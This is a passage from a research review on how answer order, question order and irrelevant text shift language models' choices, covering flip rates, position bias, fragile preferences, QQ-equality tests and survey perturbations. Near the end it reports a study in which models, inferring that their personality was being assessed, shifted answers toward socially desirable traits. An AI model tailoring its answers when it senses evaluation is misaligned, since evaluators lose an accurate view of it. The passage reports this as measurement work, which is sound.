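| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.35, 0.217, 0.217, 0.217 | 0.058 | 0.035 |

Model 1 gives the same answer in every order to 92% of the questions and picks A for the rest. Model 3's answer depends on the order for most questions, but its changes go in nearly all directions. A user would trust the two very differently, and an engineer would need different remedies. The score can even be zero when many answers change, if the model leans towards A on some questions and equally towards D on others. In tests by Ok and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a set of questions about everyday physics and Llama-3.2-3B on a set of logic problems had nearly the same score,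 with opposite combinations of the two factors.

The spread that Zheng and colleagues used splits in a similar way if the orders are balanced. When the correct answer is at a given letter, a model's accuracy is the share of questions it always gets right plus F times its accuracy on the flipping questions. The first part is the same for every letter, so the spread is F times the spread among the flipping questions. Hanna and Feng's results show that a model can have a small spread and still flip often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a spread of only 0.4 points on MMLU, yet 22.5% of its answers changed across the rotations. Reasoning before answering removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's lean, cutting its spread from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%.

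### Which questions flip

Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew in 41 versions of open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on up to 12 benchmarks each. The flip rate was strongly related to accuracy, with more accurate models flipping less often (rank correlation −0.95). The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) and depended more on how strongly the model favoured certain letters on a separate sample of questions.

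The first correlation follows partly from arithmetic. If a model's answer to a question flips, at least one of its answers across the K rotations is wrong, so at accuracy A the flip rate can't exceed K × (1 − A). A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. At 75% accuracy or lower, any flip rate is possible, but the correlation among those results was still −0.88.

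Flips were more common when the two leading options had similar probabilities. In a random pair of one question that flipped and one that stayed stable, the flipped question had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap reflects more than whether the model knows the answer. The three-part sum in the table above suggests why. With two options, an ordinary swap changes the answer only if the combined effect of place and letter is larger than the content's d, and d is large when the model knows the answer well. In the radiator question, heat kept 32% to 44% of the probability even when Phi-3-mini chose something else. These results fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, although Ok and colleagues caution that their results show an association, not a cause.

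### Stronger and newer models

If reordering changes a model's answer when two options have nearly equal probability, the model should seldom change its answers on a test that is easy for it. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past Law School Admission Tests, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled.

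| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original | Right only when shuffled | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
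| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

No model's accuracy changed significantly. The share of changed answers includes only those that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two small models were often wrong, so they may have changed their answers more often than this share indicates, by switching from one wrong option to another.

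Not all of these changes can be attributed to order, because the models generate their reasoning with some randomness. When Ku ran the same questions five times without reordering the options, GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on 93% of them, and the distilled 7B model did so on 35%. Five runs have more chances to disagree than two, but random variation of this size could account for all of the changes in the table. Ku also infers from the near-equal gains and losses that the small models were answering erratically and not by position. That inference is weaker, because a shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured position about as often as out of one, so a position bias would also produce near-equal gains and losses.

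Ok and colleagues made the comparison directly for three newer OpenAI models. They asked 535 MMLU questions with the options in four rotations, requested a one-letter reply, and then repeated the first rotation.

| Model | Any change over four orders | Two runs, same order | Two runs, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
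| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more often when the options were reordered than when the order stayed the same. For the other two models, a flip rate reported without the repeat runs would have suggested an order effect that the experiment didn't find. GPT-6 Luna was far less consistent than GPT-5.6 Terra, so a newer generation of model isn't always more consistent.

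The table also shows why flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. GPT-6 Luna's figure is 34% when counting any change across four orders, but 21% when averaging the changes between two. As *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) points out, testing more orders can only reveal more flips. Order effects also grow with the number of options, according to *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), which counts disagreements between pairs of orders.

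Decision models vary at least as widely as chatbots in how often reordering changes their answers. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions with three or more options. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, the experimenters swapped two answers on questions about social groups. Jev changed its answer on 0.1% to 2.1% of the questions, depending on the category, and another decision model, Von, never did. General language models not tuned for such decisions changed theirs on 14% to 73% of the questions. Larger models were not always steadier, since the version with 4 billion parameters changed its answer less often than the one with 9 billion.

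### Why the score can stay the same when the answers don't

In Ku's test the distilled 7B model lost 150 correct answers when the options were shuffled and gained 158 others. Its accuracy rose by less than a point while its results on 308 questions changed. In general,

accuracy in one order = share always right + share that flip but are right in that order

Accuracy can differ between the orders tested by no more than the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order. But the flip rate can be high even when accuracy is the same in every order, because some answers can change from wrong to right while equally many change from right to wrong. Changes from one wrong option to another don't affect accuracy at all.

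*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a decision model on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, with the answer options in four rotations. Accuracy varied by only 0.8 points across the rotations, but the model gave the same answer every time to only 62.6% of the questions. On the corresponding biology questions, accuracy varied slightly more, by 1.3 points, but the model gave the same answer every time to 89.4% of them. In the original order, it got 62.5% of the cybersecurity questions with unstable answers wrong, compared with 21.3% of those with stable answers.

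*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B with extra safety training on 1,402 questions that ask which of two people did something. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". Across three rotations of the options, the model switched between "unknown" and a named person on 7.8% of the questions. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95.3% when it came second or third. Yet using a single fixed rotation instead of all three would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 points.

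Such a small error can still determine whether a model passes a test. Han required in advance that the model choose "unknown" on at least 93% of the questions. On a larger set of 8,139 questions, Han assigned the option orders in ten equally defensible ways, and the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%. The model failed under eight of the assignments and passed under two.

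## Does order only break ties, or does it reverse preferences?

When a question has a correct answer, a model that changes its answer with the order must be wrong at least once. A choice between two paint colours has no correct answer, so a change doesn't show an error. Suppose a model picks sky blue when sky blue comes first and aqua when aqua comes first. It may have no preference between them and break the tie by taking the first, or it may prefer aqua but still pick sky blue whenever that comes first. Both cases count as one changed answer in a flip rate. Breaking a tie does the user no harm, but in the second case the user sometimes gets the option the model otherwise prefers less.

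### The same option twice

An experimenter can create a perfect tie by offering the same thing twice. Buchanan and Foster did this with 170 portfolios, printing each one as both option A and option B. Economists call the requirement that an option be as good as itself reflexivity. Here it means that the two labels should get equal probability, which the experimenters measured with the index

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

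R is twice the share of the less probable label, so it is 1 when the labels get equal probability and 0 when one label gets all of it.

Most of the 12 models failed badly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.27 and the other nine scored below 0.1. The scores for the two Claude and two GPT models come from 20 sampled answers per portfolio. With so few answers, even an unbiased model would average only about 0.82, but the best of these four, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.07.

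Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option. Replacing A and B with other labels made no meaningful difference, so an option's position probably matters more than its label. Wording also had a large effect. Ministral 3 8B's score rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when the prompt gave the portfolios as a compact list, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 after a neutral rewording.

These failures are harmless in themselves, since both labels lead to the same portfolio. It is harder to tell whether a favoured position can also outweigh a model's preference between options that differ.

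### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, propose a way to tell a tie from a hidden preference. They ask a model to choose between a and b many times, using both orders equally often, at temperature 0 and at temperature 1. Then they count how often the model chooses b across both orders combined.

| Preference for b over a | b's share at temperature 0 | b's share at temperature 1 |
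|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile | About 50% | Above 50% |
| None (indifferent) | About 50% | 50% |

At temperature 0, a 50% share means that the model picks the same position in both orders, so each option wins once. Both indifference and a fragile preference can produce this result, and only the runs at temperature 1 can distinguish them.

Their worked example assigns a utility of 5 to option a and 5.1 to option b, and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins (5.2 against 5.1 when a is first, 5.3 against 5 when b is first). To imitate temperature 1, they add a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility. When b is first, it loses only if the random number is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. When a is first, it loses if the number is below −0.1, so a wins 62.5% of the time and b wins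 37.5%. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, so the model has a fragile preference for b.

In a real model, temperature divides the logits instead of adding noise to a utility. Let d and p again stand for the contributions of content and place to the log-odds of the better option. At temperature τ, the log-odds are

(d + p)/τ when the better option is first, and (d − p)/τ when it is second

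As the temperature τ approaches 0, only the signs of these numbers matter, so position determines the choice whenever p is larger than d. At τ = 1, the better option's average share is above one half whenever d is positive, however small.

Exact indifference requires d to be zero, which must be rare. With enough samples, nearly every pair on which the model looks indifferent would turn out to be fragile. Breaking a tie and distorting a preference therefore differ in degree, and the important quantity is how much the model prefers the option it gives up.

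The average share is also a poor measure of that amount. If d is 0.5, the better option wins 62% of the time without a place bonus, but only 52% if p is 3. Yin and colleagues suggest that an option chosen 80% of the time is more strongly preferred than one chosen 60% of the time. That comparison is reliable only if the two pairs have similar place bonuses.

### Colours and résumés

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small models from 2024. The models chose the better colour for a child's room in one task and the stronger of two job candidates in the other. There were four quality tiers, and both options always came from the same tier. For the colours, the experimenters kept only pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the results can show what causes order effects but not how common they are. The table gives the share of choices that went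 to the first option at temperature 1.

| Options | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, best tier | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| Colours, second tier | 89% | 15% | 86% |
| Colours, third tier | 31% | 20% | 60% |
| Colours, worst tier | 21% | 15% | 16% |
| Résumés, best tier | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Résumés, second tier | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Résumés, third tier | 3% | 1% | 8% |
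| Résumés, worst tier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first position when the options were good and the second when they were weak, though they switched at different tiers. The larger Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, did the same with colours, choosing the first option 91% of the time in the best tier and 2% in the worst. So p changes sign with the quality of the options and is not a fixed bonus.

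The experimenters tentatively suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training, overrating options above it and underrating those below. This fits the table only if the model exaggerates more for whichever option comes first. It doesn't explain the results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three plain colours at temperature 0.

At temperature 0, every model picked the option in the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. To look for hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues then ran each colour pair 600 times at temperature 1. One colour won significantly more than half the time in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and tier. Five of these preferences were slight, with the winner chosen 54% to 56% of the time. In the other three, Claude 3 Haiku chose pale linen over oyster 64% of the time and black over hot pink 61%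 of the time, and Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time.

Those three results are the safest evidence. The published p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which are suitable when the winner is predicted in advance. Two-sided tests would leave seven significant results, and a strict correction for twelve comparisons would leave only these three. Three clear cases are still enough to establish that order can override a preference and doesn't always just break a tie.

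With résumés, 5 of 12 pairs showed a hidden preference, the largest being 66% to 34% in Llama 3 8B. Claude 3 Haiku showed none, but the method can miss a preference when position has a very large effect. For example, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two top-tier résumés in all 192 trials at temperature 1. When that happens, each résumé wins exactly half the time across both orders, so the model looks indifferent even if it has a preference based on content.

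In the second-best tier, GPT-4o-mini favoured both the second résumé and female candidates. When a woman was listed first and a man second, these preferences conflicted, and it chose the woman 41% of the time. When a man was listed first and a woman second, it chose the man only 6% of the time. Across all tiers, position had a larger effect than gender in all three models.

### Does a preference seen only at temperature 1 count?

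Raising the temperature doesn't change a model's preferences when it answers with a single token, because the logits stay the same. An experimenter who can read the probabilities can measure those preferences without raising the temperature. Buchanan and Foster ran each pair in both orders, took the log-odds of the same portfolio in each, and averaged the two, which cancels the place bonus and leaves d. For single-token answers, sampling hundreds of times at temperature 1 is a slower way to estimate d. The argument is weaker for a model that reasons before answering, since a higher temperature also changes the reasoning it writes.

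*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' preferences are consistent with one another, using choices that seem as arbitrary as possible, between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. Each model made 20,000 comparisons for each kind of choice, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question. The models showed clear preferences. They chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and 65% to 75% of the time they chose the name that was more common among babies born in 2020.

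In an earlier set of comparisons that covered every possible pair, Blumer and colleagues took a vote across the 50 wordings for each pair in each order. They then looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest results. The best ranking contradicted 7% of the results for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. If a pair's winner changes with the order, any ranking must contradict one of its two results, so at most 14% of the name pairs can have changed. Single wordings were less consistent, with 10% to 28% of results contradicted for nearly all the name questions. Combining the wordings therefore reveals a fairly consistent ranking that is harder to see in any one prompt.

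This supports treating the averaged preference as real, but only if it also holds when the prompt is reworded, which the colour and résumé experiments didn't test. Yin and colleagues used one wording for each task, and a 54% preference found with one wording could easily reverse with another. Also, a user who asks once, in one order and at a low temperature, gets the option in the favoured place, not the averaged preference. A preference that holds under both reordering and rewording can reasonably be called the model's own, while one that has only been shown to hold under reordering is better described as a slight lean.

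Sampling at higher temperatures may also reveal less about newer models. Blumer and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three models at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7, and the share of choices going to the first option barely changed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between baby names, that share was 82% at every temperature. If the model had chosen the first name with a probability of 0.82 in every pair, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would have raised the share to nearly 100%. So even at temperature 1, its choices must have been nearly deterministic in most pairs, determined by position in some and by the names themselves in others.

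| Share going to the first option | Numbers | Names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 82% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | not tested |

Across the two orders of a pair, each position wins once if the model chooses by content, but the same position wins twice if it chooses by position. Claude Haiku 4.5's 82% share for the first name therefore means that it chose the first name in both orders for at least 64% of pairs. With cities, the same model showed almost no overall lean, while GPT-5 Mini had the strongest lean, towards the second position. As with the bias scores for exam questions, an even split doesn't rule out order effects, because pairs where the first position wins twice can offset pairs where the second does.

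### A sooner or a later reward

If two options are really tied, even a modest improvement to one should decide the choice in both orders, so improving an option is a good test of a tie. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows this test. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Each model saw 960 prompts, which also varied the order, labels, scenario and deadline by which the money was needed. The table shows how often three of the models gave the same answer in both orders.

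| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month reward arrives in time, so it is the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.7 always took it and GPT-5.4 nearly always did. The small Qwen model took whichever reward was listed first. Its choices were split almost evenly between the two rewards, which could be mistaken for indifference from the totals alone.

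With these deadlines, reversing the order moved Qwen's choices by up to 100 percentage points, whether the later reward was $100,000 or $500,000. This wasn't an ordinary tie, because making the later reward five times as large should have broken one. Either the effect of position outweighed any effect of the amounts, or the amounts had no effect.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as tie-breaking predicts when the prompt gave no deadline. Each model's answer changed with the order in 4 of 48 pairs of prompts. Both models always chose the later reward when it was $300,000 or $500,000, so each model's four changes must have come from the 16 pairs where it was $100,000.

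Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are harder to classify. Without a deadline, Haiku chose the later reward 100% of the time when it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. Sonnet did so 94% and 17% of the time. Haiku's percentages imply that it chose the later reward in both orders in 11 of the 48 pairs and the sooner reward in both orders in none. Position decided its choice in the other 37 pairs. Haiku therefore shows some preference for waiting, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues go too far in treating its 62% average as an artefact of position, as they also do with Sonnet's 55%.

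### Where order matters least and most

Buchanan and Foster measured how the influence of place falls as a preference gets stronger. They gave seven open-weight models three kinds of portfolio pair, with 1,260 comparisons of each kind in total. They then counted how often a model picked the same place in both orders. The strength of preference in the table is the average size of the log-odds after removing the place bonus.

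| Pair of portfolios | Strength of preference | Decided by place |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Nearly equal, judging by the model's other choices | 1.8 | 42% |

Order never mattered when one portfolio was better in both respects, and it mattered most when the two were close. When position decides the choice, the model picks the portfolio it prefers less in one of the two orders. A user who asks once, in a random order, would therefore get the less-preferred portfolio about 7% of the time when return has to be weighed against risk, and 21% of the time when the portfolios are nearly equal. So order does reverse preferences, but in these models it reverses mainly the weaker ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 shows that a model can choose by position alone even when the choice looks easy to a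 person.

The favoured position can also change within a single task. In the main set of portfolio pairs, being listed first raised Qwen3-8B's log-odds of choosing a portfolio by an average of 0.30. In randomly drawn pairs, it lowered them by 0.99, so the model favoured the second position. Yin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between good and weak options. Measuring a model's favoured position once is therefore not enough to correct its later choices.

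## Does an earlier question change the answer to a later one?

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans two separate questions, whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes for Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

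The next table shows how the two answers were related. It leaves out people who didn't answer yes or no, so ratings calculated from it are somewhat higher.

| Asked first | Both honest | Only Clinton | Only Gore | Neither | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 0.490 | 0.045 | 0.177 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Gore | 0.563 | 0.026 | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.225 |

With Gore first, more people trusted both men and fewer trusted neither, but the share who gave two different answers hardly changed. This second regularity is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For any two yes/no questions A and B, it is

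P(A yes, B no | A first) + P(A no, B yes | A first) = P(A yes, B no | B first) + P(A no, B yes | B first)

The equality requires only that the two answers differ equally often in both orders, so the ratings can change. Probability theory alone doesn't guarantee this, because different people answer in each order. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants. It can hold even when question order pushes two ratings apart. In a 1995 poll on Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between their ratings grew from 21 points to 31, but the share of differing answers was 0.40 in one order and 0.41 in the other.

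### Where the equality came from

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum system. In its simplest version, the model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles to each other. The probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. When the person gives an answer, the arrow moves onto that answer's axis.

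Suppose the two "yes" axes are 45° apart, and the arrow lies between them, 33° from Clinton's and 12° from Gore's. Clinton's rating is 70% when his question comes first, and Gore's is 96% when his does. After either answer to the first question, the arrow is 45° from both axes of the other question, so whichever man comes second is rated 50%. More generally, if the "yes" axes are an angle θ apart, the second answer differs from the first with probability sin²θ. That probability is the same whichever question comes first and whatever the first answer was, so the equality follows. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in versions with more dimensions.

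The flat version doesn't fit the Gallup poll, because it requires people to switch from yes to no at the same rate as from no to yes. With Clinton first, 8% of those who trusted him said no about Gore, while 38% of those who didn't trust him said yes about Gore. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci tested requirements of this kind on existing data in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2016), and the simplest models failed in most cases. The versions with more dimensions are still possible but harder to test.

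One poll clearly broke the equality. In 1999, Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. In one order, 34% of respondents gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19% in the other. Interviewers had described the accusations against each player just before asking about him. Wang and Busemeyer treat this as an expected exception because their derivation assumes that only the first question and its answer affect the response to the second. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that these descriptions could count as part of each question, in which case the equality should hold.

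### Repetition passes the same test

A much simpler process also satisfies the equality exactly, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Let u be the probability of a yes to A when A comes first, and v the same for B. A repeated answer never differs from the first, so

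P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [ u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v ]

Reversing the questions swaps u and v, which leaves the formula unchanged. The ratings still depend on the order, because the probability of a yes to B when B is asked second is ru + (1 − r)v.

In the poll, Clinton was rated 50% and Gore 68% when each was asked about first. With these ratings and r set to 0.4, the model predicts 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore when each is asked about second, very close to the real 57% and 60%. It also predicts that the two answers differ 30% of the time in either order, compared with the real 22%. This is probably because the model assumes a person's fresh answers are unrelated, whereas people who trusted Clinton also tended to trust Gore.

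Simple repetition doesn't explain survey answers well in general either. It always pulls the two ratings towards each other, so it can't explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole grew. It also predicts larger order effects when the ratings are further apart, but Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to their quantum interpretation with a wider class of models in which people repeat choices. At least two quite different processes satisfy the equality, so satisfying it doesn't show which process produced the answers.

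A failure can be more informative. If people repeat a yes more readily than a no, the share of differing answers changes with the order of the questions, by an amount proportional to u − v. A language model that tends to keep agreeing would fail in this way, but only on pairs of questions whose ratings differ when each is asked first.

### The test on a language model

Kang found no earlier test of the equality that kept a language model's answers in the conversation, and ran one on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This is the small model that chose between rewards by their position in the experiment described above. For each pair of questions, Kang asked the first and recorded the probabilities of its two answers. Kang then added one of those answers to the conversation as the model's reply, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. After doing the same with the other first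 answer, Kang could calculate the probabilities of all four combinations of answers without sampling. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order.

Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old polls, three were copies of those with new names (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced Clinton and Gore), and five were new. For the 13 pairs based on polls, the letters A and B stood for the answers, and Kang averaged the results over both ways of assigning them. In one framing, Kang asked directly for the model's judgement. In the other, used for eight pairs, Kang told the model to answer as an average American survey respondent in the year of the poll.

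The Clinton–Gore pair shows how much the letters and the framing mattered. Each figure is the share of differing answers in one order minus the share in the other.

| Who answered | Difference between orders |
|---|---|
| Gallup's respondents | −0.003 |
| Qwen, first letter assignment | −0.56 |
| Qwen, letters exchanged | +0.92 |
| Qwen, average of the two | +0.18 |
| Qwen as a respondent in 1997, average | −0.57 |

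With the direct framing, 5 of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02. For 4 of the 13 lettered pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the pair passed.

A model can pass this test even when question order changes its answers considerably, as Qwen did in one case. In one order, Qwen answered no to both questions with near certainty. In the other, it answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. Order therefore changed the probability of yes by 39 percentage points for each question, but the equality still held because the answers to the two questions never differed within either order. A model that always repeated its first answer would produce the same figures. The 0.39 is an average of about 0.68 with one letter assignment and 0.09 with the other.

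Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had more than 99% of the probability in over half of the measurements. With the direct framing, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, as were 7 of the 8 with the respondent framing. A mistake in reading the probabilities probably didn't cause this, since the offered answers together received practically all of the probability and sampled answers matched the probabilities in spot checks. Kang's study doesn't establish whether the cause was training, the one-letter format or strong preferences.

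### Why one model's probabilities are not a poll

Gallup's 50% means that half the people polled said yes. Many of them were close to changing their minds, so a slight influence moved the total by a few points. A model that answers yes with a probability of 99% has no such spread of opinion. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% is a shift of 0.28 in log-odds, which would move the model only from 99.0% to 99.2%. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would not notice the change. A much larger shift toward no would reverse nearly every answer at once.

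Saturation also makes the QQ equality nearly useless as a test. If every probability were exactly 0 or 1, the two answers would either always differ or never differ in a given order. The difference between the orders could then only be −1, 0 or 1, so a model could easily pass by luck. When the instructions were reworded slightly to use the respondent framing, one pair of questions from a 1979 survey moved from almost 0, a near-perfect pass, to −1.00, the worst possible failure.

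Raising the temperature would spread the answers out, but the spread would come from random sampling, not from people with different opinions. Kang suggests combining many personas or models instead, and reporting each one's result as well as the total, because failures in opposite directions can cancel. The failures under the two letter assignments for Clinton and Gore partly cancelled.

Answers that are already spread out may not represent a population either. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a large US census survey. After they corrected for order and label biases, the answers were close to uniformly random, so the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Even matching people's answers on each question separately would not be enough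 to reproduce a result like the Gallup one, which depends on how the answers to two questions are related. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models can agree well with people on separate questions without reproducing the relationships between their answers.

### Ten changes to a survey question

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested a wider range of edits on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. It made ten changes to each question, including typing errors, synonyms, a paraphrase, a reversed answer scale and the removal of "don't know". Nine models answered every version 25 times, giving 167,400 answers in total. The published version has 18 models and 334,800 answers, and according to Kang it found a bias towards the last option in almost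 all the models.

In the nine-model version, paraphrasing a question usually changed the answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms. Combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale changed them most in every model except Phi-3.5-mini. Adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers towards the centre of the scale. When the prompt included a statement that the research was very important and the model had better not refuse, two of the smaller models refused more often, while the larger ones changed little.

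When the prompt was changed, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers as before on more than half of the questions. Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5% on average. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but this measure favours models that always give the same answer. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two answers, two sets of 25 runs of an identical prompt would have matching counts only 11% of the time. The smaller models did answer more randomly, and the experiment didn't repeat the original prompts, so it can't show how much of the difference came from this randomness. Separate samples of real people would also score badly, even if each person's opinions were stable.

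Each of these prompts contained a single question, so the results concern wording and answer options. They can't show whether an earlier question matters.

### Adding a question or swapping two

With only two questions, swapping their order also tests the effect of adding an earlier question, because the first answer can't depend on a question that hasn't been asked yet. Gore's rating was 68% when respondents were asked about him first and 60% when they had already answered the question about Clinton. The drop is the effect of adding the Clinton question and the respondent's answer to it. Clinton's rise when he came second is the effect of adding the Gore question.

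In 12 of Kang's 18 pairs with the direct framing, adding the other question first moved the probability of at least one answer by more than 30 percentage points, and in one case by 99. In four pairs, neither answer's probability moved by more than 2.5 points. For the lettered pairs, these figures are averages over the two letter assignments. They all come from one small model, so they show that an earlier question can completely reverse a later answer, but not how often this happens in other models.

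The added element also has two parts, the question and the reply. If the later answer changes by the same amount whether the earlier reply was yes or no, the question is responsible. If it shifts toward the earlier reply, the model may be repeating that reply or keeping its answers consistent. Kang's procedure measures the later answer after each reply, so it could separate the question's effect from the reply's, provided the probabilities weren't saturated.

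An experimenter needs a third question to measure the effect of order alone. Comparing the answer to C after A then B with the answer to C after B then A changes only the order of the earlier questions. Removing A also removes its content, and may still not change the answer if B raises the same issue, as with the redundant sentences described earlier. Kang's conversations end after two questions, so they can't be used to measure the effect of order alone.

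An earlier question sometimes changes people's answers to a later one considerably. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 78% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, compared with 88% among people who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect when they asked 874 people in Germany two questions about political solidarity, one concerning Germany and one concerning Europe. A model that never showed such effects would therefore still resemble people in some cases.

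Additional questions can also reveal what a questionnaire is for. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many items from a personality test a model saw. The extra items added no facts about any one trait, but they let the models infer that somebody was assessing their personality, and the models' answers moved towards traits that people consider desirable. By contrast, adding unrelated questions to the decision model Jev's requests had almost no effect.

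## Does text with no bearing on the question change the answer?

Jev is stable when unrelated questions are added, but chatbots may not be, since any sentence in the prompt can affect their answer. The effect of irrelevant text depends largely on whether the experimenter picked it at random, chose it by hand to mislead, or searched for the text with the largest effect.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

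In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, and the added sentence compares it with the age of somebody else's father. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to work step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. It solved every version of only 6% of the problems, though this is a strict standard because each problem had about 40 versions.

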